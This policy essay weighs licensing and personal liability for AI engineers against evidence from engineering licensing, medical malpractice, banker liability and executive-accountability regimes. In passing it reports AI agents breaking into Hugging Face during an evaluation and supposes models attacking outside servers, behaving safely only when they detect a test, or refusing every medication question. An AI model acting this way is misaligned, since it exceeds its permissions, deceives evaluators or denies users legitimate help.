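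By the NTSB's corrected count, 34 states still exempted utilities from engineering licence requirements. *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), reports that the agency wrote to governors in autumn 2019. NSPE opposes such exemptions in every industry, as Hamilton (2019) explains in *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption*. According to CBS News, an official at the board's meeting complained that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while most let unlicensed people design gas systems.

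### What researchers have measured

Economists have mainly studied how licensing affects prices, pay and employment. Hur and colleagues scored each state's requirements for engineers, such as exams and years of experience, and compared the scores with survey data on earnings from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2 percent more. After adjusting for education, experience and other differences between people and states, the gap shrank to less than 1 percent and could easily have been due to chance. The results for working hours were similar.

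A likely reason is that unlicensed engineers can do most of the same work, so a licence does little to limit competition. The data also covered only what each state required, not who had a licence, which would tend to hide any effect. Hur and colleagues did not measure accidents, defects or the quality of engineers' work.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, come closer to measuring quality, though for occupations in general. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing raised prices, but customers were also willing to pay more, which offset 80 percent of the increase. This suggests that customers saw some improvement, but not enough to make up for the higher prices. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by about 12 percent.

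The amount customers will pay for licensed engineers is a weak guide to public safety. A hotel owner might pay extra for one, but the people under the walkways had no say in the contract. AI can also harm people outside the contract, as when a model attacks the servers of a company that never used it.

There seems to be no study that compares accidents under strict and loose engineering licensing laws. Such a study would be hard to do even for gas pipelines, where some states exempted utilities and others didn't. When the NTSB reviewed fifty years of its own investigations, it listed only seven earlier accidents like the one in Merrimack Valley, or about one every seven years nationwide. Even if the exemption doubled the risk, researchers would need many decades of data to detect the difference. Serious accidents at AI labs may be just as hard to study if they are rare.

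### Why software licensing stalled

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. There was no national licensing exam for them, so the state's licensing board initially relied heavily on candidates' experience. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, came out against licensing the following year. It considered licensing premature because the field had no agreed body of knowledge to test, and it doubted that a licence would make software more reliable.

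Ten state boards backed a proposal for a national licensing exam in software engineering, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE, two arms of the electrical engineers' institute IEEE, and the Texas board then developed the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). It opened in 2013 and drew 81 candidates over its first five sittings. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES, the national council that runs the exams, reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. It stopped offering this one after April 2019.

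Few people took the exam because few had a use for the licence. A civil engineer needs one to seal a city's plans, but hardly anyone asks for a seal on software, and the industrial exemption covers most people who write it for an employer. The usual route also requires four years under a licensed engineer, and few programmers have a licensed boss. The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether licensed programmers would write safer software, but it suggests that a voluntary licence for AI engineers would attract very few people.

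The ACM's objection is harder to answer, because compulsory licensing would also require agreement on what the exam should cover. University programmes in AI engineering now have many courses in common, but evaluators still disagree about how much testing an AI system needs.

### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

Sharma thinks the lack of agreed standards is itself a reason to license AI engineers, because a profession would have to develop them. Medicine also had low standards in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. It improved as licensing, longer training and shared standards spread.

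| | Professional engineers today | AI engineers under Sharma's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the licence | Each state | Preferably one federal board |
| Who needs it | Mainly people who approve public works | People who build commercial AI products |
| Who is outside it | Most staff of manufacturers, and of utilities in many states | Research labs and open-source communities |
| Where technical standards come from | Mostly expert committees and building codes | The board and professional associations |
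| Who can discipline | State boards | A professional tribunal, perhaps with a federal agency |

Under Sharma's proposal, colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal, which could order training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence. The tribunal could act on harms that courts seldom compensate, such as biased decisions or invasions of privacy. Sharma also wants courts to judge licensed engineers by their profession's customary standard of care.

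The Hyatt case shows that a tribunal can work, but it took four and a half years, in which time an AI lab would probably have replaced its model several times. Sharma concedes that state medical boards are often short of staff and money and that the public finds their discipline too slow and too lenient. Sharma proposes better funding, open proceedings and a separate enforcer such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

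Setting standards for AI engineers would be a bigger difficulty. Engineers can calculate the load that a steel connection must carry, so Missouri's tribunal could check the walkways against a definite requirement. Naser (2025) points out in *The Engineer's Dilemma* that licensing boards seldom write such rules themselves and rely on committees of experts. Sharma's model for AI standards is the American psychiatrists' manual of mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. A frontier lab's methods could change completely in that time.

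Sharma replies that no profession has complete standards. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and an incomplete standard can still forbid the worst conduct. This argument is persuasive for a few basic rules, such as never recording a pass for a test that did not run, or checking that a test environment cannot reach the internet, but less so for questions of judgement, such as how much testing to do.

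The power to refuse an employer is the most attractive part of the plan at a frontier lab, where staff are usually highly skilled but have little control over the release date. Sharma gives the example that Meta could not order its engineers to publish the weights of highly capable models if the profession decided that doing so was against the public interest.

The engineering cases offer little evidence that licensed employees use their power to refuse approval. Two PEs signed off on the Merrimack Valley project, though the exemption meant their employer didn't need a seal from either. Refusal works only when the employer needs a licensed person's approval and can't easily get it from someone else. A lab with hundreds of licensed engineers could ask another one. The board could make that harder by requiring the lab to show the second engineer the first one's written reasons for refusing.

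Sharma's definition of the profession could also leave out some of the most dangerous work. People who explore the technology in research labs would not need a licence, just as a physician researching a treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would decide whether testing a model counts as engineering. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release, so the staff who designed that test might not have needed a licence. An exemption for internal research would then excuse staff at AI labs from licensing, as the industrial exemption did for manufacturers' engineers.

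Closing that gap would bring many people under licensing and raise the question of responsible charge, the principle that an engineer who seals a design is supposed to control the decisions in it. If AI models write most of a system's code and people read only part of it, an honest engineer might have to refuse to seal it, or the licensing board might have to accept much less control than it expects of a bridge designer.

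### Would a licence protect the established labs?

Economists usually object that licensing lets existing practitioners keep out competitors without improving the work. Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify, including those for barbers and hair braiders, and notes that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But even strong critics accept licensing for some services, especially when customers can't judge quality and mistakes hurt other people. Sharma argues that AI fits that description and that the evidence against licensing in general is too weak to rule it out for AI.

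Sharma also proposes safeguards. Half the members of the board could be people who don't practise AI engineering, and the Federal Trade Commission could use competition law against a board that shut out rivals, as it has done with other professions. Licensing individual engineers could help new companies, because someone who left a large lab could use their licence to reassure investors and customers. Licensing companies or models would instead favour companies that can afford the paperwork.

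Strict state laws barely affected engineers' pay, which gives Sharma some support. But the laws that Hur and colleagues studied left most engineers free to work without a licence. Sharma's plan would cover everyone who builds commercial AI products, so it would be closer to licensing in medicine than in engineering, and its effects on pay and entry could be much larger.

The first generation of AI engineers would be harder to license fairly than later ones. If newcomers needed four years under a licensed AI engineer, the first licensees would have to be exempt from that requirement, as Texas's early software engineers were. Most of the obvious candidates work at the large labs, so for several years newcomers might need a job at one of those labs or at a start-up that had hired one of their engineers. Founders would also have to pay for a licensed approver, which a large lab would already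 employ. The licensing board could make newcomers less dependent on the labs by accepting supervised work at universities and independent testing groups, but it would have to resist pressure from the companies that supply most of its experts.

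## How has malpractice liability changed what doctors do?

Nobody seems to have compared accident rates under strict and loose engineering licence laws, but economists have made such comparisons for malpractice law for decades. Carroll, Cutler and Jena report in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (2021) that about 75 percent of American doctors will face at least one negligence claim in their own name, and that the average doctor spends 11 percent of a career with a claim open.

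Medicine is also easier to study than other professions. States set their own malpractice rules and have changed them at different times, so researchers can follow patients in a state that changed its law and compare them with patients in states that didn't. They can also study patients who had no right to sue. Hospitals record what they did for each patient, what it cost and whether the patient survived. AI labs publish nothing comparable, so doctors are the best available guide to how skilled people behave when a court could find them personally negligent.

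### Patients who could not sue

For many years, active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over careless treatment in a military hospital. Their spouses and children could, and so could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals under a military contract. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit affects treatment.

Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers' treatment on base, where they couldn't sue, with their treatment off base, where they could. They then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, which removes general differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also looked at soldiers who gained the right to sue when their base hospital closed and they were sent to civilian hospitals. Both methods gave about the same answer. In records covering nearly 12 million people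 from 2003 to 2013, spending on hospital stays was about 5 percent lower for patients who couldn't sue, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often.

The results may not carry over exactly to other hospitals, because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, which gives them less reason to order an extra scan for the fee. But the results are especially relevant to AI labs because when a soldier's spouse sued over treatment on a base, the defendant was the federal government and the doctor owed nothing. If doctors on base still ordered more tests for patients who could sue, they weren't doing it to protect their savings.

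Liability can also lead doctors to treat less. In a related study of childbirth, military doctors performed about 4 percent more caesareans when the patient couldn't sue, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* (2020). An operation can injure the mother, so a doctor worried about lawsuits has a reason to avoid it, whereas a blood test rarely hurts anyone. Approving an AI release is like operating, because a user can sue over a launch that went wrong but hardly anyone can sue over a two-week delay. Liability should therefore make the approver more inclined to delay.

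### Limits on damages

Many states cap what a jury can award for pain and suffering. If the threat of lawsuits makes doctors more careful, caps should make them less careful. Zabinski and Black tested this by comparing five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that had no new caps. Their working paper found that avoidable hospital injuries rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps, according to a Jotwell review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise noticeably. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), also links caps to more preventable harm.

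Zabinski and Black's study is some of the strongest evidence that malpractice liability protects patients. Its main weakness is that the injury counts come from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black also concede that something else may have changed in those five states at the same time.

Most studies have found little or no link between malpractice liability risk and the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Studies of childbirth were more evenly split, with nine finding no link and seven finding limited evidence of one.

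Sage and Underhill's *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, accepts the conclusion but points out a problem with the underlying studies. In 21 of them, researchers measured liability by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, which could hide any benefit from the threat of lawsuits.

The newest review, Courtemanche and Garuccio's *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (2026), covers more than 100 pieces of evidence and had funding from a hospital association. They conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages reduce claims and overall medical spending and attract doctors, generally without making patients worse off. The evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed, even though tests are what doctors mention most often when they talk about lawsuits. For childbirth procedures,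 Courtemanche and Garuccio counted 10 findings of a decrease after reforms, 10 of an increase and 30 of no detectable change. They warn that a finding of no change can mean either that nothing changed or that the data were too noisy to show a change.

Caps on damages are a poor test of personal liability because they mainly change how much an insurer pays. Carroll and colleagues note that most doctors pay no damages even when they lose, much like the police officers in Schwartz's study. A claim still takes up a doctor's time, harms their reputation and causes worry, and a cap does little to reduce those effects.

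Changing the standard of care may affect what doctors do more than changing the size of awards. Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but found no decline when states relaxed their standards. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been worse. If AI engineers responded the same way, a court that held every lab to the best common practice would mainly affect the labs that lag behind.

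Georgia, South Carolina and Texas changed their laws to require emergency patients to prove gross negligence. Researchers found no drop in scans, even though juries could no longer hold emergency doctors liable for ordinary mistakes, and spending per visit fell only in Georgia. A law that made AI engineers liable only for gross negligence might also do little to reassure them, at least until they had seen courts apply it.

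### Extra tests and avoided patients

Defensive practice mainly means doing more than the patient needs, usually by ordering tests or referrals, or avoiding the patients and procedures most likely to lead to a lawsuit. According to Newswise, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six high-risk specialties in May 2003, during a volatile period for malpractice insurance. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reports that nine out of ten of the 824 who took part said they practised defensively. Many described ordering scans that the patient didn't need. About four in ten had narrowed their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients with complicated problems.

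These doctors were describing their own behaviour during a political fight over limits on lawsuits, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Their answers may also have had little to do with the law. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status* reports that 68 percent of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64 percent in the five states with the lowest.

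Carroll and colleagues used Florida's records of emergency patients and malpractice claims, rather than doctors' own accounts, to compare 295 emergency doctors who faced a claim with 414 similar doctors who didn't. After a claim, the accused doctors saw 9 percent fewer patients and spent 5 percent more on each one, mostly because they ordered more laboratory tests and scans.

The details suggest that the doctors did not order those extra tests because they had learned from a mistake. A doctor accused over a pregnant patient spent more on all patients, not just pregnant ones. The response was just as large when the accusation came to nothing as when the insurer paid a large sum. It also included scans for ordinary back pain, which experts consider wasteful. NBER's *Malpractice Allegations Alter Practice Patterns of Emergency Department Doctors* (2021) found that accused doctors treated fewer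 patients but did not avoid complicated ones in particular, and that some moved to another hospital.

*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) links insurance and court records from one Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and patients did no better. The effect spread to departments not involved in the case but faded within ten weeks. Doctors reacted the same way whether the hospital won or lost, and far more strongly when someone assaulted a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that doctors were responding more to fear than to money.

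The accused doctors in Florida changed their behaviour for much longer than the doctors in China did. This may be because the claim in Florida named the doctor, whereas in China the court ruled for or against the hospital, but that is only a guess because the two health systems differ in so many other ways. Both results, like the military one, suggest that freeing staff from having to pay damages would not by itself stop defensive practice.

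Nobody has measured defensive practice at AI labs, but the medical examples have plausible counterparts.

| What a doctor does | What someone at an AI lab might do |
|---|---|
| Orders a scan that will almost certainly be clear | Runs thousands more questions of a kind the model already answers safely |
| Refers the patient to another specialist to share the decision | Sends the release to another committee, which sees the same results |
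| Gives up an operation that often has complications | Trains the model to refuse every question about medication or suicide |
| Turns away a complicated patient | Declines to test the model for the most dangerous abilities |

Kim and Li (2024) measured the share of MRI scans in Chinese hospitals that found anything wrong. After lawsuits, that share fell because doctors ordered more scans that found nothing. An AI lab could detect unnecessary tests in the same way, by tracking how often its additional tests reveal a fault. If it doubles its testing after a lawsuit and finds no more faults, the new tests are probably meant to protect it legally.

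Extra testing may still protect the person who orders it. Anupam Jena and colleagues found evidence that it protects doctors, according to Harvard Medical School. It may also do more good in an AI lab than in a hospital, because American patients already get a lot of tests, while the Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week. Even an evaluator who kept testing out of fear of liability would probably find something useful in a second week.

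### Why claims are a weak warning

Lawsuits deter carelessness only if patients tend to sue careless doctors and leave careful ones alone. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) tested this in New York by matching more than 30,000 hospital records, which doctors had reviewed, with malpractice claims across the state. It estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. This ratio understates the mismatch, because most claims in the sample were about injuries that the reviewers didn't consider negligent. Only about 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence made a claim.

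Lawyers and insurers correct some of these mistakes later. *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006) reports that doctors who reviewed 1,452 closed claims found no medical error in 37 percent of them. Most of those patients received no payment, while most patients harmed by an error did. So the system does distinguish between good and bad care, but only after the doctor has been through the claim. In Florida, the average claim came more than a year after the injury and took over two more years to resolve.

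About 60 percent of claims lead to a payment, and the average payment in a national study was $355,631. If 1.5 percent of negligent injuries lead to a claim, a rough estimate of the average payment per negligent injury is 0.015 × 0.6 × $355,631, or only about $3,200. The doctor's insurer pays it, and the doctor's premium usually stays the same because insurers have traditionally set premiums by specialty and place. Hospitals often pay the premiums for their doctors. Premiums do respond to the law. *With noneconomic-damage caps lifted, medical liability rates jump* (Henry, 2025) reports that they rose in Illinois and Georgia after courts struck down those states' caps on noneconomic damages. But careful surgeons in Atlanta would have paid the increase as well as careless ones.

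Doctors also know little about the law that is supposed to influence them. Sage and Underhill write that rumours, anecdotes and insurance prices shape doctors' beliefs about it more than evidence does. They also worry that the threat of blame can crowd out better reasons for being careful, such as concern for patients and pride in the work.

AI users might have clearer evidence of what happened than patients do. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't know what happened, but a chatbot user's family may have a complete record of the conversation, although that record won't show which employee, if any, was careless.

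### Doctors with several claims

Studdert told Medical Xpress (2019) that a single malpractice claim is little evidence about a doctor, but that several in a few years are a warning. Studdert, Spittal and colleagues (2019) followed 480,894 American doctors to find out what happens to those with bad claims records. Between 2003 and 2015, 89 percent had no paid claims, while the 2.3 percent with two or more accounted for nearly 39 percent of all paid claims.

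Doctors with five or more paid claims had 45 percent higher odds of leaving medicine than doctors with none, yet almost 93 percent of them kept practising. They were no more likely to relocate. Studdert and colleagues think this is probably partly because hospitals must check a national register of malpractice payments before letting a doctor work there. But these doctors had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where no colleagues are watching and where, according to Studdert, doctors who endanger patients least belong.

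Repeated lawsuits therefore identified some risky doctors but did not remove most of them. AI has no such register, so an engineer who falsified a test result could move to another lab that knew nothing about it. If the large labs started to check, the engineer might join or found a start-up with no safety team. A licensing board could prevent that by revoking the engineer's licence, but only if start-ups were also required to use licensed staff.

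### Suing the hospital, or nobody

In 1994 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed making hospitals liable for all malpractice against their patients, including mistakes by independent doctors who practise there. This rule, called enterprise liability, places responsibility on the organisation instead of the individual. A hospital treats enough patients for an insurer to base the premium on the hospital's record. It can also fix causes of error that no single doctor controls, such as a confusing drug label or too few nurses at night. The Clinton administration had considered a similar rule for health plans in 1993 but dropped it after doctors objected, partly because they feared losing control over their work.

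Mello and colleagues' 2020 review favours enterprise liability, which makes the organisation liable instead of the individual doctor. Sage and Underhill add that most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups, so suing them individually is even less likely to improve care than it once was. No state has tried enterprise liability on a large scale, so the case for it rests mostly on economic theory and on research that traces most medical errors to organisations. AI labs already operate under something similar in practice, since plaintiffs mostly sue the company. Formally adopting enterprise liability would prevent plaintiffs from replacing a "John Doe" placeholder in a lawsuit with an engineer's name.

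Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidents from a public fund, and in return they generally can't sue for damages. Since 2005 an injured patient hasn't had to show that anyone made a mistake, only that the treatment caused the injury. Patients can still complain to an independent commissioner, and a tribunal can discipline the doctor. The scheme therefore separates paying the victim from judging the professional, which a lawsuit combines.

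It is hard to say whether New Zealand's no-fault scheme has made doctors less careful. The same scheme covers road accidents, and Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths in New Zealand and Quebec after both places stopped people from suing drivers. Others, using American data, found no effect from similar laws. A no-fault fund for AI injuries would spare bereaved families having to find evidence inside a lab. But if taxpayers financed it, labs would have less reason to prevent injuries. A levy based on each lab's safety record would restore some of that incentive.

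The University of Michigan tried to make malpractice lawsuits unnecessary without taking away patients' right to sue. In 2001 its hospitals began investigating injuries themselves and telling patients what they found. If the care had been careless, they apologised and offered compensation, and if it had been reasonable, they explained why and defended their staff. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the programme began. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 16 months to 11, and compensation costs fell by more than half.

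The programme may not explain the whole fall in claims, because claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Later studies of similar programmes have the same problem. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviews 18 studies of ways to reduce claims and complaints, five of them on programmes like Michigan's. Fourteen of the 18 had no comparison group. Michigan also had an unusual advantage, because the university employed its doctors, insured them itself and often accepted legal responsibility in their place. A hospital whose doctors each had their own insurer would need every insurer's agreement before it could apologise.

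Like the University of Michigan's health system, an AI lab employs the people whose mistakes it would usually pay for. It could therefore investigate a death within weeks and tell the family what its testing had missed. Garcia's family waited almost two years for a settlement in principle. If engineers were personally liable, each would need a separate lawyer, who would probably advise against telling the family anything.

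### One patient at a time

A doctor treats one patient at a time, whereas many employees work on an AI model that reaches millions of people. The emergency doctors whom Carroll and colleagues studied saw roughly 3,300 patients a year, which would be about 130,000 over a 40-year career. At a rate of one fatal mistake per 10 million patients, such a doctor would have only about a 1 percent chance of ever making one. A model with 900 million weekly users that harmed one in 10 million of them each week would harm 90 people a week, so a model can be dangerous at an error rate that would be excellent for a doctor.

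Scale also changes the effects of defensive practice. A doctor who orders needless scans repeats the expense with every patient, which is why economists worry about it. A lab runs an evaluation once per model, so an unnecessary $100,000 test of a model with 900 million users would cost about a hundredth of a cent per user. Avoidance, however, does more harm at scale. When a surgeon stops doing a risky operation, patients can look for another surgeon, but a model that refuses to discuss medication refuses everyone who uses it, including people with nobody else to ask.

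Hospital records show which doctor was in charge of each patient, and the studies of individual doctors depend on those records. There is no equivalent record for a frontier model, so an insurer could not track which engineers were careful.

Claims against doctors are also common enough to become routine. About 3 percent of Florida's emergency doctors faced one each year, and most kept working. A lab's staff would instead learn about personal liability from one or two famous cases. In China, where hospitals are sued regularly, even departments that weren't involved treated patients differently for weeks after a lawsuit. The first verdict against a named AI engineer would be far more unusual, so other engineers might react more strongly, even if the court blamed the wrong person.

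## What happens when officers and employees are pursued in person?

A doctor who loses a malpractice case usually keeps their personal assets because an insurer pays the damages. In 1870s New England, marriage law exposed some bankers to losing much of their household's wealth if their bank failed, while others risked much less. Economists have used this difference to test whether people run an organisation more carefully when their own property is at stake.

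### Bankers who married before and after the law

When a national bank failed in that period, its shareholders, who usually included its managers, could lose the value of their shares and owe up to the same amount again. How much creditors could collect from a manager depended partly on when he had married. Under the old common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. The New England states passed laws protecting a wife's property, but these generally covered only couples who married afterwards.

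*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers had married before or after the introduction of marital property laws that limited newly married bankers' liability. Banks whose managers married after the laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital, put off admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

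Age may explain some of the difference in risk-taking, since managers who married later were probably younger and young bankers may be bolder regardless of the law. But age alone would not explain why Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. They also found no sign that the protected bankers' extra risk-taking led to more investment.

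This is some of the best evidence that personal exposure makes people careful, but it comes from unusual conditions. The managers controlled the lending themselves, and no employer reimbursed them. Creditors didn't have to prove that anyone had been careless, because the managers owed the debt once the bank failed. A founder who sets an AI lab's release dates has similar control over risk, but an evaluator does not, and would also have an employer to cover a judgment before it reached the family savings.

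### Officers who answer for a company's conduct

Modern laws more often attach a duty to a job. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. California's abandoned perjury clause for AI developers took the same approach.

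Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. He had signed the certificate, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers blamed the fraud on his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

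Because of certification, many chief executives now have division heads sign their own certificates first, which spreads the duty down the organisation and gives the chief executive something to rely on. The effect on honesty is harder to judge. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the act companies manipulated accounting estimates less but real spending more, for example by cutting research to reach a profit target. The act also tightened auditing, so nobody can say how much of either change came from the signatures. An AI lab whose chief executive had to certify a list of safety tests might likewise run every test on the list and neglect any that were missing from it.

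American prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant knew about the violation for some offences against public health. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about both. His staff told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

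The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. Someone who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. Courts have since imposed heavier penalties than Park's $250 fine. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg producer Quality Egg, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated when the company sold them. A judge still sentenced each of them to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

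If this rule covered rushed model releases, it would hold the right person liable. An evaluator who asked for two more weeks and didn't get them could argue that they were powerless to prevent the release, but the executive who refused could not use that defence. However, the doctrine applies only where there is an underlying offence. Shipping food from a dirty warehouse is a federal offence even if nobody falls ill, whereas releasing a badly tested model is not, so there is no violation that an AI executive could be guilty of failing to prevent.

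### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later extended to most other financial firms, assigns responsibility in advance. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can discipline the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank must also certify every year that lower-level staff whose jobs could do serious harm are fit for the work.

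Parliament originally planned to presume senior managers responsible unless they could prove otherwise, but the government dropped that idea before it took effect. Cases have been rare. In nearly five years, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, opened 34 investigations and completed one successful enforcement action (Sheen, *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*). Investigations had reached 53 by the time of *Rumblings over UK review of ‘bad apples’ regime*, which reports that the only person penalised in the first six years was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for mishandling a whistleblower's complaint.

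A more useful case for AI labs came from TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England and one of the bank's two regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the contractor involved. Abarca was not accused of lying, and the fine was not compensation for customers. The two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

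According to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*, only three cases against senior managers under the conduct rules had succeeded by the time the PRA fined Hunter, the former head of Wyelands Bank. Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer, so the regulator had little difficulty establishing who was responsible. Other recent cases concern candour. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a growing willingness to act against managers who withhold important information. Fuenmayor was the only person at BancTrust who knew the full facts of two overseas matters that the FCA thought he should have disclosed. Staley lost again in 2025, when a tribunal upheld a penalty against him for recklessness about what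 Barclays told the FCA.

British banks now demonstrably have documents showing who is responsible for what, but the evidence that their managers behave better is mostly opinion. In a 2020 PRA evaluation, the great majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were reporting on their own conduct to their own regulator. Researchers also have no obvious comparison group, because all British banks came under the regime on the same day.

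The industry does not seem to want to abolish the regime. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports a widespread wish to streamline the rules without losing their benefits. The government and both regulators want to halve the burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Most of the first changes took effect on April 24, 2026. They simplify criminal record checks, references and the statements of responsibilities, among other things, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). A bill now before Parliament would also let the regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them in advance, as they must now, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

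The reform is a useful warning about cost, because every bank has had to maintain the statements, maps and annual certificates, while Britain's regulators have disciplined very few people under the regime. Defenders can reply that the paperwork itself influences behaviour, because a manager who has signed a statement accepting responsibility for an area may look after it even if no colleague has been fined.

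### Technical staff who lied

American prosecutors have mostly pursued technical staff below board level for deceit. The clearest case is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer. From about 2006, he and his colleagues were designing a diesel engine for the American market and realised that it could not meet the emissions limits. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, they wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official test and cut its emissions only then. Liang's task was to make the software recognise the test's pattern of driving, and he later helped colleagues lie to regulators who had begun to ask questions.

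Liang pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors, but in 2017 a judge still sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. This was harsher than prosecutors had asked for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017). The case did not require anyone to define the standard of care for a diesel engineer. The equivalent in an AI lab would be someone who trained a model to behave safely only when it detected an evaluation, then showed the results to a regulator.

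Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, also went to trial for hiding a data breach. In 2016 hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download the details of 57 million customers and about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. A similar breach in 2014 had already led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. Sullivan had testified to the commission about Uber's data security, but he did not tell it about the new theft. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement describing the theft as security research. Sullivan later falsely told a new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

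A jury convicted former Uber security chief Joe Sullivan of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and in March 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review it. Prosecutors charged nobody for leaving keys in the code, which was arguably more careless, coming after a breach of the same type two years earlier. A case like this one would pose little danger to an AI engineer who misconfigured a test environment, but a great deal to one who falsely told investigators that the model had never left it.

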